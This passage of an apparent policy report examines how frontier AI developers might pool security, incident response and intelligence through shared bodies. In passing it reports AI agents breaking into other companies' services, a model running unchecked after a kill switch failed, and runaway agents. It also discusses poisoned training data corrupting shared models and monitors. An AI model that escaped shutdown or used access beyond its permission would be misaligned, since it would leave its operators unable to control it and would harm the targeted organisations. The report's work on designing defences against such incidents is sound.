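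Companies need to practise disconnecting from their common body. Fladgate reports that an automatic kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company could disconnect for one day every few months and see what breaks. It would need enough staff of its own to get through that day, so pooling would save it less money than it might have hoped.

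### Frontier development under one roof

Some proposals would pool far more than security work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States with its allies, that would train frontier models in heavily secured facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He expects it to be more secure than separate projects run by large companies or single states. At the time, he judged that no company had reached SL3.

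The security case for a single project is strong. Like a shared site, it would save on buildings and scarce specialists. Governments could pay for measures that Gekker and colleagues say individual companies can't justify commercially. A project without American competitors would also have less reason to rush a test, and rushing contributed to what went wrong at Irregular.

The risk of theft after pooling depends largely on how attackers respond. If they would have made one attempt on each of five companies, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft was 41 per cent. If they make all five attempts on the single project instead, the chance is still 41 per cent if the project is no better defended than the companies were, but it falls to 18.5 per cent if better defences cut the chance per attempt to 4 per cent. When attackers redirect all their attempts in this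 way, one project is safer against theft only to the extent that its defences are better. A successful thief would also get more, because the model would combine the best methods of every company that joined.

Merging doesn't automatically reduce the insider threat either. Suppose each of five companies has 50 employees with access to its weights, each with the same yearly risk as the common body's analysts. If the merged project keeps all 250, the chance of at least one disloyal employee is about 22 per cent, the same as across the five companies, but that person can now reach everything. If only 80 people need access, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Keeping the number that low may be hard in a project run by several allied governments, since each will want its own people inside.

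Merging is hardest to justify as a defense against sabotage. When several developers train models independently, investigators can check one company's model with another's, and customers can switch if one turns out to have a backdoor. A single project would lose both protections. If someone corrupted its training data, every later model and monitor built from that data might have the same fault. The project could have separate teams train two models in separate compartments, but it would give up part of the saving that justified the merger.

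It would be sensible to build and test the defences before moving anything valuable behind them. The pilot could hold a dummy weights file for its first year while government testers try to steal it. If the testers succeed, the companies will have lost only the cost of the pilot, because their real models are stored elsewhere.

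## Who would run a common body

A warning exchange, an on-call response team and a pilot site would each need an operator that rival companies are willing to call with bad news. The operator would need staff who understand frontier models, a lawful way to receive classified intelligence, and someone outside the membership who can replace its leaders if they perform badly. No existing organisation meets all these conditions. The main candidates are two industry bodies, a US government clearinghouse and two proposed partnerships between companies and the state.

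| Candidate | Members | Funding | Powers | Classified intelligence | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | Six frontier developers | Members | Those its members grant by contract | No known channel | Its members |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, others undecided | Probably industry | Setting standards, enforcement undecided | None announced | Undecided, with no government oversight planned |
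| Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse | Federal agencies, AI developers, infrastructure companies | Existing agency resources | Coordinates repairs, cannot order them | Yes, through the National Security Agency | President and Congress |
| AI-ISAC, proposed in 2025 | AI companies, perhaps other industries | Undecided | Voluntary exchange | Whatever agencies pass on | Undecided |
| AI Threat Fusion Center, proposed in 2026 | US agencies and frontier developers | Shared | Exchange and assessment, no penalties | Yes, for cleared staff | Officials and companies jointly |

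### The industry's own organisations

The case for an industry body is that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that develop them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, reports that most of the critical expertise for an AI-related national security crisis is outside government. The government's specialist teams are typically small and overextended.

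Industry has also moved faster. FMF members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, four months before the US government's AI Action Plan called for an official sharing centre. The FMF would be the quickest organisation to expand into a common body, because it already has a contract, staff and some trust among six competitors. It would need to hire responders, take calls from outsiders such as hospitals and hosting companies, and publish figures on its work. But its members fund and control it, so no independent party could make it warn the public about an incident that embarrasses one of them.

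Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a second organisation, SAFA. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July called for a US body to test the most powerful models before release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

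SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026, and reports differ on how far along it is. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) says the companies were already approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that nobody had formally contacted some of the candidates, and that some may no longer be under consideration. Both accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that The Next Web had not independently verified them.

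SAFA's reported remit does not include incident response. 李 lists four tasks: supporting outside tests before release, writing rules for how developers report incidents, working out how companies should meet their existing safety promises, and certifying auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. A developer whose weights were stolen could learn from SAFA's rules what to report and by when, but it would have to get help with the response elsewhere.

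The founders originally wanted government involvement. Stan reports that the plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support inside the Trump administration, while 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be true. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, so official backing could still come later.

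The list of possible scientific advisers raises a problem of independence. It includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's testing centre. SAFA would certify auditors, and METR already evaluates the founders' models, so Barnes would at least have to stay out of any decision about METR.

### What a government can add

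Governments have intelligence and legal authority that companies lack. A developer that finds a suspicious login can see its IP address and time. An intelligence agency may know who rents the server it came from and what the same group stole last year. Police can seize the server, and a prosecutor can charge the person using it.

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* made a similar argument about dangerous capabilities. Under its plan, company staff or outside testers who found such a capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass the report to those who could defend against it. The developer could restrict access to the model, and the government could tighten export controls or use the capability for defense. Both need time to prepare these measures. The same channel could carry a warning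 about a stolen model.

The US government already has a coordination group, Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may waste effort on the same flaw. A senior official describes a team of government and industry engineers who check reported flaws, decide which matter most and work on repairs (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). Gold Eagle's members include the director of the National Security Agency, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026).

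Gold Eagle deals with flaws in the software that banks, utilities and other essential services use. Its announced work doesn't include break-ins at AI developers or control incidents. Participation is voluntary, and participants have no duty to report, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House declined to name the companies involved, though its cyber director told Reuters that they include developers of open-source AI models. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

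Gold Eagle could also handle incident response, because the right agencies already take part. But developers would have to hand over their incident files before knowing who would protect them.

A government operator would also have to overcome a recent loss of trust. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company called narrow. Anthropic restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the government's use of its control as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider whether reporting it to the government could cost it weeks of sales.

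The government's testing centre is also weak. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings, though others hope that closeness to the president will bring money. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* reports that the White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force, whose head, Jay Clayton, must develop plans for responding to AI-enabled threats. Those plans would help the government respond, but developers would still need people to carry out their own plans.

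Some people conclude that no White House should control such a body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead. California is moving towards stronger state powers. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), its governor released recommendations in November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The developer could still hold the controls, because its engineers would carry out the state's order. California has no foreign intelligence service, so it could add legal authority but not classified warnings.

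### Partnerships between companies and the state

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. It could warn every kind of company that uses AI, which the FMF can't easily do. If a stolen model turned out to be good at attacking hospital software, the AI-ISAC could alert the hospitals' ISAC within the hour.

Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, told an industry event that the government wanted to get the relationship right so that companies would not later create "a separate, parallel group". Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. The FMF's exchange is already running, so the government has arguably missed its chance to avoid parallel groups. An AI-ISAC that opened now would do better to connect existing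 exchanges than to replace them.

The centre's wide membership would also limit what developers told it. Six companies might describe a weakness in their monitoring to a few analysts under contract, but probably not to an organisation with hundreds of members. An AI-ISAC would therefore need a small inner group for frontier developers and a wider one for the companies they might have to warn.

A private organisation could also act as the go-between. The Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security* offers a clearinghouse between developers and the federal government. The clearinghouse, independently governed but affiliated with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, would combine findings from laboratories that the paper says "cannot legally exchange" them. That overstates the legal barrier, since FMF members already exchange some findings under contract, but a neutral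 organisation could still help with findings that their agreement doesn't cover.

Hersman, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI and former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would handle classified intelligence. It would begin with biological threats, where companies and governments have no established channel for sharing information, and leave cybersecurity flaws to existing bodies. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and signs of foreign targeting, but withhold identifiable user logs and proprietary information. Intelligence agencies would tell the companies what real attackers are trying to do.

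Most of the developers' employees could not read the original intelligence, because they would have no security clearance. Hersman would use "tear lines", which separate a secret report from a version that more people may see. Suppose an agency learns from an informant that a foreign weapons programme is buying access to models through a chemical supplier. The agency would keep the informant's organisation above the line and put only the pattern of purchases and questions to look for below it. A developer can turn that pattern into a detection rule the same day.

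The centre would help most with warnings that no company could produce alone. It would also run classified tests of models and pass on warning data in a crisis, but it wouldn't send anyone to rebuild a developer's servers. Hersman argues that export control law makes the present arrangement worse than it looks, because a company that sends weapons-related findings to the wrong recipient can face criminal liability. Saying nothing is safer for the company, so a formal centre with clear rules on who may receive such findings could lead it to report more.

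Hersman wants firewalls to prevent regulators and police from using companies' reports to punish them. Developers may doubt that the government would respect a firewall in an emergency. If the firewall is too broad, a developer could also report its own negligence to the centre and then claim that regulators may not act on it. The firewall should protect the report but leave regulators free to investigate the same facts independently. Hersman's model for oversight is the National Counterterrorism Center, which was created after the attacks of September 2001 and has its own legal authority and privacy rules. Congress would probably have to provide similar authority here, and she warns that solutions requiring new powers may arrive too late.

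### Why members comply

A voluntary body can enforce high standards when its members have something to lose. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives have heard their plants' grades in front of one another, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

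INPO also relies on a federal regulator that can close plants. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning report, and the chairman and president soon left.

AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to want their competitors to be safe. American utilities mostly served separate territories, so they gained few customers when another utility's plant shut down, while an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. The law also requires reactor owners to share the cost of compensating victims after a major accident. When an AI developer withdraws a model after an incident, its customers can move to a competitor the same day. Developers could create some of the same common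 interest by paying into a shared fund for victims of control incidents, with companies that take worse precautions paying more.

SAFA's planners chose a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American brokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board has more public than industry members. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the commission has had a chance to review the decision.

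SAFA as planned would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would lack the law and the government agency that back FINRA. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points to a partial substitute, a voluntary commitment that leading developers made with the White House. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke them. The same could apply to SAFA's members if they publicly promised to follow its rules. But a company could avoid that risk by promising little, and the commission would usually act long after the incident.

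In a study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues examined seven existing security regimes and drew four illustrative models for AI from them. Each model gives developers a different reason to comply.

| RAND's model | Reason to comply | Familiar parallel | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforces security standards | Legal penalties | Security rules for chemical plants | Congress let those rules lapse in 2023 |
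| Government authorises developers for federal use | Access to federal contracts | FedRAMP, which vets cloud services | Little hold over a company that can do without the contracts |
| Industry consortium certifies companies | Partners demand the certificate | Payment card security standard | Someone must be willing to refuse business |
| Self-regulation with closer government help | Useful intelligence and advice | Existing ISACs | Members can ignore the advice |

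The payment card standard works because shops need to accept cards, and card companies can penalise shops that neglect security. Cloud companies could put similar pressure on developers that rent computing from them. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with those developers, and jointly refusing to serve a developer could be an illegal boycott. Insurers, or governments buying AI services, would be more neutral enforcers.

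A response team depends on members calling early, and they will hesitate if it can fine them for what it finds. Powers like FINRA's would therefore hinder a response team, and INPO's confidential grading would suit it better. If SAFA eventually gets the power to punish members, it should leave incident response to a separate organisation.

### Rule-writing by rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The companies that found a common body could write rules that shut competitors out of the market even if they act in good faith. For example, a founding company that runs its models only on its own servers may consider it basic safety that a developer can switch off any model after release. A developer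 that publishes its weights couldn't meet that requirement, because other people have copies.

It could also be a good rule for some models, because nobody can recall them. But SAFA's founders have a financial interest in whether it is judged to be one. 李 reports that SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and that the planners don't expect Meta or many open-weight developers to be in the first round. Those developers would avoid the early costs, but if their models later crossed the threshold, they would have to follow rules that others had written.

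Voting rules can entrench founders too. In a six-member body that admits new members by a two-thirds vote, an applicant needs four votes, so three founders who vote together can keep anyone out. A published test would be fairer, such as one that admits any developer whose model reaches a stated capability and whose security passes an outside check. Members could still disagree about an applicant, but only over whether the evidence showed that it met the test.

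ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. There is a good case for this. If a model does harm, it is clear who is responsible, and the company can't excuse itself by pointing to a certificate from its competitors. A company that bears the consequences of its own mistakes also has a reason to prevent them. Finally, separate defences are less likely to fail together.

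Zuckerberg's view works less well when an incident involves more than one company. Meta had to learn from Irregular that its model had broken into another company's service. Hugging Face couldn't hold OpenAI responsible until it knew whose agents had attacked it. Meta's membership of the FMF suggests that it accepts some sharing of warnings. A common body that helps trace incidents but leaves each company responsible for its products would meet much of his objection.

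### Developers outside the founding group

Leaving a developer out harms the members as well. In the earlier example of an attacker who tries five companies in turn, instant sharing among all five left 1.94 expected break-ins. If one company neither sends nor receives warnings, the number rises to

(0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) + 0.7 = 2.47.

The excluded company suffers about 0.31 of the 0.53 extra break-ins, and the four members suffer the other 0.22.

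This is a strong reason to admit xAI, the developer of Grok, which is outside the FMF. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has sued OpenAI, so OpenAI may not want xAI to see its incident files, but the two companies can exchange attackers' addresses without sharing those files. If both use the same response team, different investigators can handle each company's cases.

Mistral, a French developer, could join an exchange of indicators on the same terms, with extra care over European privacy law. Sharing classified intelligence with it would be harder. Hersman suggests that her centre could later work with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. France isn't a member, so Mistral would still depend on whatever its own government passed on, even if the centre expanded in this way.

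Full membership for Chinese developers seems unrealistic while the US government accuses several of them of copying American models. A developer behind a distillation attack could use shared indicators of the attack to learn which accounts to abandon. But a notice that a company's agent is inside someone else's network reveals little, and every developer needs to be able to send and receive such notices. The national response teams could pass them on, since they already exchange warnings across political divides. Anyone who can stop a runaway agent should be on the emergency contact list, whether or not their company qualifies for membership.

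Governments and companies began to cooperate more widely in November with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and, despite Gomez's complaint about a cartel, Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The text also mentions collective responses to new threats.

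The call brings FMF members together with developers outside it, but it doesn't appear to create an organisation to carry out the promises, and BetaKit notes that enforcement is unclear. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed. Companies like Mistral would also find it hard to keep the promise to shut systems down, because Mistral has published the weights of many models. The British government wants to use its coming G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing regulators, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could settle some of the rules, but a shared list of out-of-hours contacts would probably take much less negotiation.

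### Two groups and one incident

Nvidia and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to promote open models and tools for security. The alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed its SAFE guidelines in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three largest developers of closed models, didn't join at launch. Companies that suffer incidents may therefore belong to a different group from the companies whose agents cause them.

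The attack on Hugging Face would have involved both groups. Hugging Face helped write the SAFE draft, while OpenAI belongs to the FMF. If the same attack happened again, the victim might send its traces to the alliance, and the developer might discuss its agents' records within the FMF. Even if both groups followed their procedures, the traces and the records could stay in separate places for a week. A company in both groups might also have to file two reports that use different definitions.

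Having two groups has advantages. Nvidia and Hugging Face can criticise closed developers more freely than an organisation that those developers fund, and investigators can get a second opinion from people who use different tools. The groups can still work together in an emergency without merging. Each could appoint a duty officer with permission to pass technical traces to the other group immediately, without asking the member that supplied them. They could practise this in a joint exercise.

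### Dividing the work

An independent non-profit response team looks more promising than asking any one candidate to do everything. It could start from the FMF's contract and contacts but have its own staff and board. SAFA could write standards if it launches, a fusion centre could handle classified warnings, and governments would keep the power to investigate and punish. Axios reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham told lawmakers that companies need quick channels to government and to one another. The response team could maintain those channels without having to control what passes through them.

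The common body's board could have nine seats, with three for developers, two for organisations that might become victims, such as hospitals and hosting companies, and four for independent experts. The developers could explain what is practical but couldn't outvote the other members. The independent members should have no financial ties to the developers and should choose their own successors, because developers who made the appointments could replace their critics when their terms ended.

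The team also should not depend on one developer for too much of its funding. Suppose it costs $12 million a year. If six developers pay $2 million each, the team can survive one departure by cutting a sixth of its budget. If one developer pays half, it could decide what the team investigates by threatening to leave. Members should commit the money for several years and pay no fee per call, so that nobody has to justify the cost before asking for urgent help.
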